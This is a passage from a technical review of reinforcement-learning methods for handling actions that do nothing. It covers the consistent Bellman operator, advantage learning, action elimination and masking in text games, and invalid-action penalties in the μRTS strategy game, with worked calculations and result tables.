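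How quickly the gap appears depends on the starting values. In a Q-table that starts at 0, the entry for the push stays at 0 however valuable the square becomes. If the push wrongly has the highest entry in the square, the new rule needs as many pushes as ordinary Q-learning to correct the ranking. At a learning rate of 0.1, halving the entry takes almost 700 pushes.

The rule doesn't change the best policy, because an agent following that policy would repeat the best action if it ended up in the same state. The two lines therefore give the same target for the best action. The second line gives a lower target than the first for any other action, so the rule can only reduce that action's value.

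During learning, the wrong action may have the highest Q-value, and the rule may then lower the value of the best action. But the action with the highest Q-value always gets an ordinary update, so if it is overestimated, its value falls until the best action's is higher. Bellemare and colleagues prove that this works for any rule whose target never exceeds the ordinary one and falls below it by at most α[V(s) − Q(s, a)], where α is a constant below 1. They assume that the program can represent every Q-value exactly, which a neural network cannot do.

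On the ledge, pushing forever keeps its value of 0, which is still better than stepping off. With this rule, the agent also chooses correctly on the slippery floor, where pushing west is safest although it usually leaves the agent in place. The rule calculates each action's value as if the agent repeated it until something changed, so pushing west still has a higher value than walking north past the lava.

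The rule still needs a reliable test for whether the state has changed. If the program at the roadside compares only what the agent can see, waiting appears to leave the state unchanged, so its value falls to 0 and the agent crosses at once. A small enough no-effect penalty would not have changed the agent's choice, but the consistent operator has no adjustable strength. Text games need a different test, because a state that records every command so far never repeats.

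### The bicycle on a coarse grid

Bellemare and colleagues tested the operator on the simulated bicycle from the 1998 experiment. Six numbers described the bicycle's state, including its tilt and the direction of the goal. The researchers divided the range of each into ten levels, stored values only at the resulting million grid points, and interpolated between them.

The bicycle almost never returns to exactly the same state, but it moves very little in each step relative to the coarse grid. One cell covers a 36-degree range of directions to the goal, while a single step, lasting a hundredth of a second, typically changes the direction by less than 0.2 degrees. The researchers treated each new state as a blend of the surrounding grid points. They counted the original grid point's share of the blend as a return to the same state and the rest as a change.

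A no-effect penalty that compared grid cells would apply to nearly every step, good or bad. The consistent operator lowers only the values of actions that are not the best. The bicycle reached the goal after fewer rounds of updates with this operator than with the ordinary rule, which at first produced policies that circled the goal forever. On a coarser grid with eight levels, only the consistent operator found a way to the goal.

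In 1998, the bicycle circled because the reward encouraged it. Bellemare and colleagues used a different reward, which gives −0.001 per step for riding round the goal and about 0.0015 for riding straight towards it. Their bicycle circled because the value estimates were wrong. They updated all the grid points together using the simulator, so the experiment tests the quality of the resulting values, not how well an agent learns from its own rides.

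### Advantage learning

A DQN that plays Atari games has no grid, and a comparison of screens is unreliable. Bellemare and colleagues therefore turned to advantage learning, an idea that Leemon Baird proposed in 1999. In their version, the target is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − α [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

The last term subtracts a fraction α of the action's current gap. It is 0 for the action with the highest estimate and lowers the estimates of all the others. It does this whether or not those actions changed anything, so the program never has to compare states. The consistent operator is the case where α equals γ times the probability that the action leaves the state unchanged.

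Each update subtracts a fraction of the current gap, which earlier updates have already widened. Once the values settle, every gap is 1/(1 − α) times its original size, or ten times with α = 0.9. The table compares the methods at a point in the maze ten moves from the exit, where the best move is worth 0.9135 under every method.

| Rule | Gap for a push against the wall | Gap for a step backwards |
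|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0.0091 | 0.0182 |
| No-effect penalty of 0.1 | 0.1091 | 0.0182 |
| Consistent Bellman operator | 0.9135 | 0.0182 |
| Advantage learning, α = 0.9 | 0.0914 | 0.1818 |

Like the penalty, the consistent operator does nothing for moves that change the state, so the smallest gap in the square only doubles. Advantage learning makes the smallest gap ten times as large.

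The drawback is that the learned values are too low. Advantage learning gives a step backwards a value of 0.7317, although an agent that steps back once and then acts well earns 0.8953. This doesn't matter if a program only picks the action with the highest value, but using the values to work out how much a detour reduces the return would give the wrong answer.

Bellemare and colleagues tested advantage learning on 60 Atari games, changing only DQN's learning rule. They chose α using five of the games. The emulator repeated the previous action instead of accepting the new one on a quarter of all frames, to make play less predictable. After 100 million frames, advantage learning was significantly better than DQN on 37 games and significantly worse on one. A variant called persistent advantage learning, which also favours repeating the same action, was better on 35 and worse on one.

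In a second test, with 200 million frames and no forced repeats, advantage learning improved the median score by 8.4% and the average by 27%. The average rose more because scores in a few games increased greatly, such as *Wizard of Wor*, where the score went from 2,410 to 9,541. In *Chopper Command*, the score fell from 8,196 to 5,431. The action gaps were clearly larger in an episode of *Space Invaders* that the researchers examined. But Atari screens often change regardless of what the agent does, so the scores are weak evidence of how advantage learning handles actions that have no effect.

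### When the deduction falls on the wrong action

Advantage learning can slow an agent down when the action it currently rates highest is not the best one, because it then subtracts value from the action the agent should be learning to prefer. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (Zhang, Gan and Tan, 2022) shows this on a row of 11 states. The right-hand side gives a reward of 1 per step. Most of the left-hand side gives −1 per step, but the far left end gives 3, so the best policy is always to go left. Early in training, going right looks better from many states, and advantage learning widens the gap in favour of going right.

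The remedy is to make the deduction only when an action's value is close to the highest one. The program measures both values from a lower bound and stops making the deduction once the action's value falls below a set fraction of the highest. The table gives the results on the row of states.

| Rule | Rounds of updates to reach the best policy | Average action gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78 | 1.65 |
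| Advantage learning | 138 | 163.33 |
| Clipped advantage learning | 113 | 15.71 |

On six small video games, the clipped version improved on DQN by 45.7% on average and the original by 20.3%. The original did slightly worse than DQN on two of the games. Munchausen DQN, another relative of advantage learning, improved on DQN by 44.4%, so the results don't show that clipping is the best refinement.

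Kadurha, Moutouo and Gaba (2025), in *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms*, also make the deduction temporary, but by shrinking its weight to 0 during training. They tested this with Q-tables on three standard control problems and report higher average rewards than with the ordinary rule. Once the weight reaches 0, the rule is the ordinary one again, and the extra gap should disappear with enough further training. This version therefore helps mainly while the agent is learning.

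Large deductions can also interfere with learning. *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning* (Iwaki, 2025) applies the idea to simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force on a joint. A program cannot list all these actions to find the best one, so the method calculates the deduction from how likely the agent's policy is to choose the action. In one running task, the deduction terms soon became much larger than the reward, and Iwaki suspects that they obscured it. The agent learned far better across six tasks when the program limited each term to the range −1 to 1. A designer who avoids choosing a penalty may therefore still have to compare the size of the deductions with the reward.

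### Learning what the actions share

The size of the Q-values relative to the gaps between actions also matters. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements from the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which an agent's average Q-value was 15 and its average action gap only 0.04. The network mostly has to learn a large number that all the actions share.

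Nagarajan and colleagues add a final layer to the network that supplies much of this common part. The rest of the network outputs one number per action, and the final layer adds k times the average of these numbers to each. For example, with two actions, outputs of 3 and 1 and k = 2, the average is 2, so the layer adds 4 to each output and the Q-values are 7 and 5. The difference between the actions is still 2, but the earlier layers have to produce smaller numbers.

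Nagarajan and colleagues usually set k to the number of actions. In the maze, with four moves, the network would then output 0.1918 for the best move and 0.1827 for the push, instead of 0.9135 and 0.9044. The gap would still be 0.0091, but that would be about 5% of the larger output instead of 1%. The correct Q-values are the same as in ordinary Q-learning, so this method doesn't need a test for changes or a tolerance for values that are too low.

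Across 57 Atari games, the new agent matched DQN's best overall score in 40% of the training time. It overestimated values less than DQN in every game, and in most games its action gap was larger relative to the average Q-value. That larger ratio may come partly from the lower Q-values rather than from wider gaps. Nagarajan and colleagues say they cannot yet explain how the layer affects either measure.

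### A reward for actions that rarely work

Wider gaps help an agent use what it has learned, but they do not help it find a first reward. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, DQN scored 0.64 points in Bellemare and colleagues' tests, advantage learning scored 0.42 and the persistent version scored 1.72. Two years after building the coloured rooms, the same researchers and a colleague took up this problem in *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter*. This time they changed the reward by adding a bonus for actions that rarely have an effect.

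For each action, the program counts how often the agent has used it, U, and how often it changed the state, E, over the whole of training. The bonus for an action that changes the state is

B = (η^(1 − E/U) − 1) / (η − 1)

where η was 40 in the experiments. An action that works 5% of the time, as picking up an object might, has a bonus of 0.83. One that works 90% of the time, as walking might, has a bonus of 0.01. An action that changes nothing earns no bonus, but it costs nothing either. Like RIDE, the method also reduces the bonus for repeated visits to a state within an episode. The program multiplies the result by 0.05 before adding it to the task's reward.

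An agent could try to collect the bonus by picking up an object and dropping it again, but each success raises E/U for both actions, which lowers their future bonuses. A fixed bonus for changing the state does not shrink with repetition.

The researchers tested the bonus on eight MiniGrid tasks with keys, doors and boxes, using a method that trains a policy directly instead of DQN. They report that the agent needed between a half and a tenth of the experience that other exploration methods needed, and that it solved the hardest mazes. Agents trained on the other bonuses also tried to pick things up and open doors, but seldom where this was possible.

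The researchers expected the bonus to fail in rooms full of objects, where an agent might play with the objects instead of looking for the exit. All the methods did worse with more objects, but in the fullest rooms only the agent with the new bonus still reached the exit consistently.

The paper leaves the problem of random changes in the environment for later work. If a clock changes the state at every step, every action appears to work, and the bonus falls to 0 for all of them. The paper first defines an effective action as one that leads to a different state from doing nothing, and by that definition the clock's changes would not count. However, the formula only compares the states before and after the action. Applying the definition would require finding out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, for example by running a copy of the environment.

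## Text adventure games: fining, blocking or devaluing commands that do nothing

A far smaller proportion of actions work in a text adventure game than in the coloured rooms, where three of the fifteen did. The player reads a description of a place and types commands such as "open mailbox". Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Interactive Fiction Games* that a vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion four-word commands. Perhaps 100 million of these are sentences the game can interpret, and perhaps a hundred would change anything in a given situation. The rest refer to objects that are somewhere else, or make no sense, like eating a chest.

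Hausknecht and colleagues built Jericho, software that tries commands to find the ones that work. It saves the game, enters a command, checks whether the game's internal record of objects and places has changed, and restores the saved game. In the opening scene of *Zork I*, it finds four working commands: open the mailbox, walk west, walk north and walk south.

An agent that chose only from Jericho's list of commands earned an average of 10.7% of the available points across 32 games. A version of DQN that had to compose its own commands, with 115 million possibilities in *Zork I*, earned 6.1%, even though its training included hints about which words were valid. Removing useless commands therefore helps, but the agent still missed most of the points. Both agents learned only from the games, unlike the general-purpose language models that *TALES* (2025) and *Playing With AI* (2026) test on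 such games.

### A penalty for invalid commands

An early DQN for text games, described in *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay, 2015), was trained with a penalty for invalid commands. It used an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, to turn each description into a list of numbers. A second network used these numbers to score every verb and every object. A command's Q-value was the average of its verb and object scores.

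They tested the agent in two games. Home World has four rooms, and a typical quest reads "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now". The agent must go to the kitchen and eat the apple. Typing "eat apple" in the bedroom is invalid, because there is no apple there. Fantasy World is larger, with 222 possible commands, and the quest they tested was to cross a broken bridge without falling off. The supplement by Narasimhan and colleagues lists the rewards:

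| Event | Home World | Fantasy World |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +1 for the quest | +5 for crossing the bridge, +5 for defeating a guardian, +10 for reaching a tomb |
| Each step | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Invalid command | −0.1 | −1 |
| Falling off the bridge or losing to the guardian | – | −0.5 |

In Fantasy World, the penalty for an invalid command is twice the penalty for falling off the bridge. In Home World, an agent that chose commands at random finished about 10% of quests and had an average reward of −1.58, which corresponds to roughly 15 invalid commands per 20-step episode.

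Averaging the scores of verbs and objects limits what the network can learn from the penalty. Suppose "eat apple" and "go east" are valid in the kitchen, while "eat east" and "go apple" are not. The values of the two valid commands always have the same sum as those of the two invalid ones, so the network cannot rank both invalid commands below both valid ones. Hausknecht and colleagues describe the same problem in their own DQN, where the agent types "take north" if "take" is the best verb and "north" the best object.

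### What a discount factor of 0.5 does

Narasimhan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5, compared with 0.99 in the maze. Without a penalty, a command that changes nothing is therefore worth half as much as the best command, rather than 99% as much. The table shows the action gap when the only reward is 1 at the end of the quest.

| Moves left to the reward | Gap with γ = 0.99 | Gap with γ = 0.5 |
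|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.5000 |
| 5 | 0.0096 | 0.0313 |
| 10 | 0.0091 | 0.0010 |

Near the reward, the low discount factor gives useless commands a lower value than good ones even without a penalty. In Home World, when one command would finish the quest, the penalty of 0.1 only raises the gap in value from 0.5 to 0.6. Ten moves away, it would raise the gap about a hundredfold, but Home World's quests are short.

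The bridge takes at least five steps to cross. Ignoring falls and the negative reward for each step, the reward of 5 is worth 5 × 0.5⁴ = 0.31 at the start of the route. An invalid command loses half of that, 0.16, and also incurs a penalty of 1, which is more than three times the 0.31 the agent can expect to gain at that point.

### Finishing the quest with a worse score

Besides the LSTM, Narasimhan and colleagues tested agents that ignored most of the word order. One only counted words, and another counted bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words. In Fantasy World, they performed as follows:

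| How the agent reads the text | Quests finished | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 82% | −12.68 |
| Bigrams | 97% | −26.68 |
| LSTM | 96% | −11.33 |

The bigram agent finished the most quests but had by far the lowest reward. The agent that counted single words had a higher reward, even though it failed almost a fifth of the time.

The step penalty explains little of this. A test episode lasted at most 250 steps, so step penalties came to at most 2.5 points. The bigram agent crossed the bridge in 97% of episodes, which earned it about 4.85 points per episode. To end up at −26.68, it must have lost about 29 points per episode to invalid commands, falls and fights. The same calculation gives about 14 for the LSTM agent. Narasimhan and colleagues name falls as one reason for the bigram agent's low reward, but they do not say how much of the loss came from invalid commands.

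Which agent is better depends on whether invalid commands matter in themselves. If the penalty is only meant to speed up learning, the share of quests finished is the better measure. The two best agents are practically equal on that measure, though the LSTM agent finished in fewer steps.

Every agent in the paper trained with the same rewards, including the penalty, so the results show that reading word order helps but not whether the penalty does.

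### Penalising repeated failures

Yin and May (2019), in *Comprehensible Context-driven Text Game Playing*, compare training with and without one kind of penalty. Their DQN played *Zork I* with a penalty of 0.1 per step and a penalty of 1 whenever the game's reply contained a phrase like "you can't" or "you don't". The agent still often got stuck. For example, it kept trying to go west although the game replied each time that it needed a machete. Such repeated failures made up 8.73% of about 2.1 million training steps.

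That reply contains neither of the two phrases, so the agent may have lost only the usual 0.1 for each attempt. Yin and May added another penalty of 0.1 for repeating a command that had just earned a negative reward, and increased it with each further repetition. Repeated failures fell to 3.51% of steps, and the agent reached its final level of play much sooner, after about half a million steps.

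This is evidence that penalising useless repetition can speed up deep Q-learning, at least when a milder penalty is already in place. It doesn't show what the penalty of 1 contributed, because both versions had it.

Yin and May also clipped rewards to the range −1 to 1. This reduced the 5 points for taking a jewelled egg from a tree to 1, so a single "you can't" reply cancelled them. If the program clipped the reward after subtracting the penalties, a rejected command already received the lowest possible reward, and repeating it could not lower the reward further.

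### Blocking commands that have failed before

An agent penalized for useless commands still has to try them to learn that they are useless. In *Learn What Not to Learn*, Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018) instead trained a second network alongside the DQN to predict which commands would fail, and removed those from the agent's choices. They call this method action elimination.

"Learn What Not to Learn" argues that learning the values of useless commands wastes experience. If a command leaves the state unchanged, its action gap is (1 − γ)V(s), and smaller gaps take more attempts to detect. The paper cites a worst-case bound in which the number of attempts grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is ten billion for γ = 0.99. Its *Zork* experiments used γ = 0.8, which reduces that factor to 3,125.

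A penalty would also reduce this number, because it widens the gap. In a state worth 1 with γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 makes the bound about 120 times smaller. Zahavy and colleagues object that penalties are hard to tune, may slow the network's learning and still let the agent try irrelevant commands. They did not compare a penalty with their method.

The second network learns from an elimination signal, which is 1 if the game could not interpret the command or gave a reply such as "you cannot take that", and 0 otherwise. This signal arrives immediately, so it is easier to predict than a Q-value.

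The program doesn't block a command after a single failure. It estimates the signal for each command and subtracts a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates. It blocks the command only if the result is above a cutoff, which was 0.6 in the experiments. As an example, suppose a command has failed on all n attempts in a room that the network always represents in the same way. With their setting for the margin and simple choices for the other constants, the program blocks the command when

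n/(n + 1) − √(0.5/(n + 1)) > 0.6

After six failures the left side is 0.590, so the command stays available. After seven it is 0.625, and the program blocks the command. The DQN then can't select it, even at random, and excludes it when computing the highest Q-value in the next state, so an overestimated value for the command can no longer distort the target.

Zahavy and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the program never blocks a valid command. The proof assumes the signal is a linear function of fixed features of the state. In *Zork*, the features came from a network that was still learning, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

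### Removing a command the agent needs

Wrongly blocking a command can be worse than wrongly penalizing it, because the agent stops collecting the experience that would correct the mistake. Suppose a trapdoor opens only after the agent has pulled a lever in another room, and neither the room's description nor the agent's inventory mentions the lever. The network's input is the text from the last four steps, so it doesn't show whether the agent pulled the lever earlier.

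If the agent has pulled the lever on one visit in ten, "open trapdoor" fails nine times out of ten. The average signal is 0.9, well above the cutoff, so the program will eventually block the command on every visit, including those when it would work, and more data makes the block more certain. A small penalty would leave the command available, and the agent could learn to accept the occasional penalty if the room below was valuable enough.

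In the experiments, blocking helped most when there were many useless commands. Zahavy and colleagues first tested it on two short quests from *Zork*. In the egg quest, an ordinary DQN did about as well as the blocking agent with 209 commands, but learned considerably more slowly with 309 commands and a limit of 100 steps. Blocking was clearly better in the second quest, where the agent had to find a troll underground. With 215 commands, the blocking agent did about as well as an agent given only the 35 relevant commands from the start.

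In the full game, where the maximum is 350 points, the agent with 131 commands scored 39 after a million steps and 44 after two million. These commands came from a guide to solving the game, so people had already removed most of the useless ones. With a more general list of 1,227 commands, the agent scored only 16, and further training did not help. It still beat earlier agents, which had scored 13.5 with about 150 commands and 8.8 with about 500.

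Yin and May's agent reached a stable score of 40 within a million steps with penalties and no blocking, so blocking commands isn't necessary to reach that score. The result isn't a fair test of penalties against blocking, because the agent had a similar list of 130 commands but a different way of reading the text.

### Predicting what will work from the history

Jain, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction*, define a command as admissible if it can change the game's underlying state. *Keep CALM and Explore* (2020) uses nearly the same definition and notes that the game does not show this state to the player. The agent has to infer it from all the commands and replies so far.

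Jain and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the history how likely each command is to be admissible. After each step it learns whether the chosen command was admissible, but it gets no information about the others. They compared three ways of using its predictions:

- Masking removes every command whose predicted probability is below a threshold.
- Dropout makes each command available at random, with the predicted probability.
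- Consistent Q-learning for histories keeps every command but lowers the values of those that seem useless.

The best threshold for masking was 0.001, so the program removed a command only when the classifier was almost certain that the command would do nothing. The program also allowed every command on a fixed share of steps, which gave the agent a chance to discover that it had been avoiding a useful one.

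The third method adapts the consistent Bellman operator, which has to recognise a repeated state. A history never repeats, so Jain and colleagues replaced the comparison of states with the classifier's prediction p. The target becomes

r + γ [ p max Q(h′, a′) + (1 − p) Q(h, a) ]

where h is the history before the command and h′ the history after it. If p is 1, this is ordinary Q-learning. If p is 0, the value of a command that earns nothing shrinks to 0.

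How well this works between those extremes depends on the discount factor. The table gives the final value of a command that actually does nothing, in a state with a value of 1.

| Predicted probability p | Value with γ = 0.8 | Value with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.980 |
| 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.908 |
| 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.497 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.8, which Jain and colleagues used for *Zork*, a command already has a low value when p, the predicted probability that it changes the state, is 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the classifier has to be nearly certain that the command does nothing before the value falls much. Uncertain predictions also reduce the values of useful commands. With γ = 0.8, a command that leads to a state worth 1 should be worth 0.8, but the agent learns 0.667 if p is 0.5. Jain and colleagues warn about such underestimates when different states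 look alike.

### SaladWorld and the troll

To test these methods, Jain and colleagues built SaladWorld, a text game with seven levels in which the agent collects ingredients for a salad. The easiest level has 4 rooms and 8 commands, and the hardest has 12 rooms and 295 commands. The agent earns 10 points for first entering the vegetable market and 5 for each further task, such as bringing a lettuce back and putting it on the counter. "Put lettuce on counter" works only if the agent has already taken the lettuce from another room, so it has to remember what it has done.

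After 1.3 million training steps, the classifier had improved the standard agent only on level 1. On the other six levels, none of the three methods made a difference by itself.

The classifier helped more when Jain and colleagues gave the agent separate output networks for different scores. An agent with 15 points has usually completed different tasks from one with 10, so the score helps identify the hidden state. The separate networks alone were enough for the two easiest levels. On level 3, only separate networks combined with masking solved the game, and masking did better than dropout or consistent Q-learning. From level 4 onwards, masking sped up learning but did not improve the final result. Jain and colleagues think those levels need better exploration.

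In *Zork I*, with 131 commands and two million training steps, the agent with separate outputs reached a score comparable to Zahavy and colleagues' agent in about half as many steps. But none of the agents got past 35 points, and all of them failed at the troll, who can kill the player. Jain and colleagues suspect that exploration was the obstacle there too. An agent that can identify which commands change the state still has to learn which of them will help it survive.

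### Learning from failed commands

Blocking useless commands throughout training can also leave an agent unprepared to play without the block. Ryu, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games*, tested this with an agent that trains a policy directly. When they allowed only admissible commands in training, scores fell in three of five games, including *Zork I*, and rose in the other two. They suspect that the agent never saw replies to failed commands in training, so it had not learned how to continue when it got one in the test.

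Their own method lets the agent try commands that fail. The program picks a random admissible command on 30% of training steps, and the agent chooses freely on the rest. This agent scored 46.3 in *Zork I*, while six earlier agents scored between 29.8 and 35.0. It scored 0 when trained without the random admissible commands, and its learning became unstable when trained only on them.

Ryu and colleagues also show that a language model used to generate commands can leave out ones the agent needs. In the kitchen of *Zork I*, the model from *Keep CALM and Explore* generated 30 commands but missed 10 of the 17 admissible ones on Jericho's list. Some of the missing commands were only rewordings of ones it had generated, such as "put down painting" for "drop painting". But the model also left out "open sack", so an agent that chooses only from the generated commands can never look inside the sack.

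### Changes the text does not show

A program that compares texts to detect commands that do nothing can get different results depending on which texts it compares. A failed command leaves the room and the inventory unchanged but, as Ryu and colleagues point out, usually changes the game's reply. A penalty for commands that leave the reply unchanged would therefore miss the first failed attempt to go west and apply only when the agent repeated it.

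Comparing descriptions of the room and the inventory also catches the first failure, but misses changes elsewhere in the game. Jericho's comparison of the internal record is more reliable, though it occasionally misses a change that the game stores in a separate variable. The table shows when each comparison would lead to a penalty, assuming that the lever's only visible effect is the reply "Click".

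| Command | Compare replies | Compare room and inventory | Compare Jericho's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go west, blocked, first attempt | free | charged | charged |
| Go west, blocked, second attempt | charged | charged | charged |
| Pull a lever that opens a distant gate | free | charged | free, if the record includes the gate |
| Look around | free | charged | charged |

Even a perfect test for commands that leave the game unchanged would flag "look" and "inventory", which can be useful. The agent can use them to learn where it is and what it is carrying, but they don't change the game's objects or places. When part of the state is hidden, a command that only provides information can be the best choice, whereas in the fully visible maze an action that changed nothing never could be.

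Suppose the agent stands before two doors. One leads to a reward of 1, and the other ends the game with no reward. A sign shows which is which, but the agent has to type "look" to read it. Guessing is worth 0.5. With γ = 0.8, looking first is worth 0.8, so a penalty of more than 0.3 makes guessing the better choice. Masking removes "look" if the classifier correctly predicts that it won't change the state, and consistent Q-learning reduces its value to 0.

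A penalty or block based on rejected commands avoids this problem, because the game accepts "look" as a valid command. Zahavy and colleagues' elimination signal works this way. Jain and colleagues based their definition on changes to the state, but their program also made the agent look around every 20 steps, regardless of its action values. In *Zork*, the standard agent did slightly better with these forced looks than without them.

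Yin and May note that in games with fighting, the extra steps spent looking can also get the player killed. Hausknecht and colleagues avoided this by saving the game before each "look" or "inventory" command and restoring it afterwards, so their agents got the information without using up a turn.

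## A strategy game: how large the penalty should be

The *Zork* experiments do not show how large a penalty should be, or whether an agent learns better with a penalty or with useless actions removed. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared several penalties with removal in μRTS, a small strategy game. They trained the agent with PPO, a policy-gradient method, rather than DQN. A PPO network outputs a probability for each action instead of a Q-value. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. PPO has no replay buffer and discards its experience after each round of updates.

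### Harvesting on four maps

Players of μRTS collect resources, build units and fight on a grid. Huang and Ontañón's agent only had to collect resources. It had a base and a worker, with resources close by. It earned a reward of 1 when the worker harvested a resource and another 1 when the worker brought it back to the base. A game lasted at most 200 steps.

To act, the agent picks a square that should contain one of its units, then an action type (do nothing, move, harvest, return, produce or attack) and details such as the direction. Usually only two squares hold a unit it can command, so a randomly picked square is right one time in 8 on a 4×4 map, but only one time in 288 on a 24×24 map.

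The researchers subtracted 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 from the reward for each invalid action. Other agents had no penalty but could pick only squares with a usable unit, which is a form of action masking. Each setting had four training runs of 500,000 steps. The table gives the average return from resources over the last ten games. In the last row, the agents trained with the mask and then played without it.

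| Setting | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Masking | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Mask removed after training | 33.53 | 25.93 | 17.32 | 17.37 |

A return of 40 means that the worker harvested and delivered 20 resources. On the smallest map, the agents achieved this average only with a penalty of 0.01. With a penalty of 0.1, the average was 30, but individual runs may have either succeeded fully or failed completely, since three runs at 40 and one at 0 would give the same average. With a penalty of 1, the agents stopped picking wrong squares but also collected nothing, so they had learned to avoid the penalty without doing the task.

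On the larger maps, no penalty setting scored above 1. The unpenalised agents picked a wrong square on 187 to 199 of the 200 steps. The penalised agents collected no more, although they almost never picked a wrong square except with a penalty of 1 on the largest map. There they made about 50 wrong picks per game, which could mean that one run in four picked wrong squares nearly all the time.

### Why a penalty of 1 was too large

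The penalty did not change the best policy. A worker that harvests using only valid actions is never penalized, so it earns 40 whatever the size of the penalty. Huang and Ontañón suggest that the penalty of 1 discouraged exploration, but the agents still explored enough to find a reward. On the smallest map, they found their first after about 2,650 steps, roughly as early as with the smaller penalties, but did not improve after that.

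A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the worker is next to a resource, and the agent has learned to harvest but not in which direction. One direction is right and the other three are invalid. Ignoring the later reward for delivery, a random attempt is worth

1/4 − 3c/4

on average, where c is the penalty. This is 0.24 for a penalty of 0.01 and 0.175 for 0.1, but −0.5 for 1. With any penalty above one third, the agent does better by not trying until it knows the direction, which it can learn only by trying.

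The penalties also add up. On the smallest map, an agent that picks squares at random is wrong on about 175 of 200 steps. With a penalty of 1 per mistake, it loses about 175 points, far more than the 40 it could earn from the nearby resources. With a penalty of 0.01, it loses less than it would earn by delivering a single resource. The software also divided all rewards by a running measure of how much returns varied, so large penalties could shrink the reward for a resource, much as clipping can in a DQN.

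Agents failed on the larger maps even with a penalty of 0, so no other penalty would have solved them. The share of random picks that are wrong rises only from 87.5% on the smallest map to 99.7% on the largest, but the chance of picking the worker falls by a factor of 36.

### Doing nothing without a penalty

Huang and Ontañón do not describe what the penalised agents did instead of harvesting. The agents may have done nothing, which is a legal action type and incurs no penalty when an agent picks one of its own units. The base would be the easiest unit to pick because it never moves.

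The worker is harder to command, because the agent has to pick whichever square the worker is on. An agent penalised for picking that square while it was empty may avoid it later, when the worker is there. This resembles the staircase problem, in which the agent has already learned not to descend by the time it reaches the stairs. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the probability of descending falls faster when the results of failed attempts are further below the agent's average. A larger penalty should therefore make the problem worse.

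A no-effect penalty would also apply to doing nothing. The table compares the two penalties over a 200-step game, with a penalty of 0.1 and no discounting.

| What the agent does | Invalid-action penalty | No-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Picks empty squares | −20 | −20 |
| Tells the base to do nothing | 0 | −20 |
| Walks the worker back and forth | 0 | 0 |
| Delivers 20 resources without an invalid or idle step | 40 | 40 |

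Pointless activity then becomes an easy way to avoid the penalty, like pacing in the maze. Walking back and forth is harder to learn than standing still, because the agent has to keep track of the worker. It might also bring the worker next to a resource by chance. A no-effect penalty might therefore have worked better here, but the experiment did not include one. In a full game, a penalty that compared whole states would rarely apply, because the opponent's units would keep changing the map.

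### Removing invalid actions

The masked agents found their first reward within about 400 steps, or two games. They reached a return of 40 after 9% of training on the smallest map and 18% on the largest.

A PPO network gives each action a score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces the score of every invalid action with a large negative number, such as −100 million. If four actions have equal scores, each has a probability of 0.25, and masking one raises the other three to 0.33. The replacement score is a constant, so training does not adjust the network's own score for a masked action. Huang and Ontañón prove that the gradient computed with the mask is still a correct policy gradient for the masked policy.

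In a DQN, the program can mask impossible actions by setting their Q-values to minus infinity before it picks the action with the highest value, as *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) does. That method also applies this mask when it computes the training error.

*VAM* (2026), a case study on chess, points out that as the penalty for a forbidden action goes to infinity, the best policy never takes one, just as with a mask. But an agent trained with a large penalty may not learn that policy. On the smallest map in μRTS, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 1 reduced the return from 40 to 0, probably because the agent lost more reward for each mistake it made while learning.

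Zabounidis and colleagues report that masking also outperformed penalties by more than 50% in another study of strategy games, *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

How much a mask helps depends on what it covers. The mask in the harvesting experiment left invalid directions available, and the agents still learned. For the full game, *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) reports that masking only the action types made little difference, but masking every invalid choice considerably improved play. Its best agent won 91% of its games against a pool of existing programs.

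But a mask doesn't correct a badly shaped reward. The agents in *Gym-μRTS* also earned rewards for harvesting, building and attacking. Training runs often ended with similar totals of these rewards but very different results in the games.

### Taking the mask away

An agent that trains with a mask gets no experience of invalid actions. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) notes that training lowers the score of a valid action that turned out badly but does not change the scores of invalid ones. The agent may therefore score an invalid action higher than a poor but valid one.

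Huang and Ontañón tested this by removing the mask after training. On the 16×16 map, the return fell from 40 to 17.32, and the agent picked a wrong square on about 166 of 200 steps. It had learned how to use the worker but not which squares to avoid. Even so, it collected far more than any agent trained with a penalty on that map.

Softmax helps explain the size of the drop. Suppose the agent gives the worker's square a score 4 points higher than every other square. With the mask, the only alternative is the base, and the agent picks the worker 98% of the time. Without the mask, there are 255 alternatives, and although each is unlikely, together they reduce that figure to 18%.

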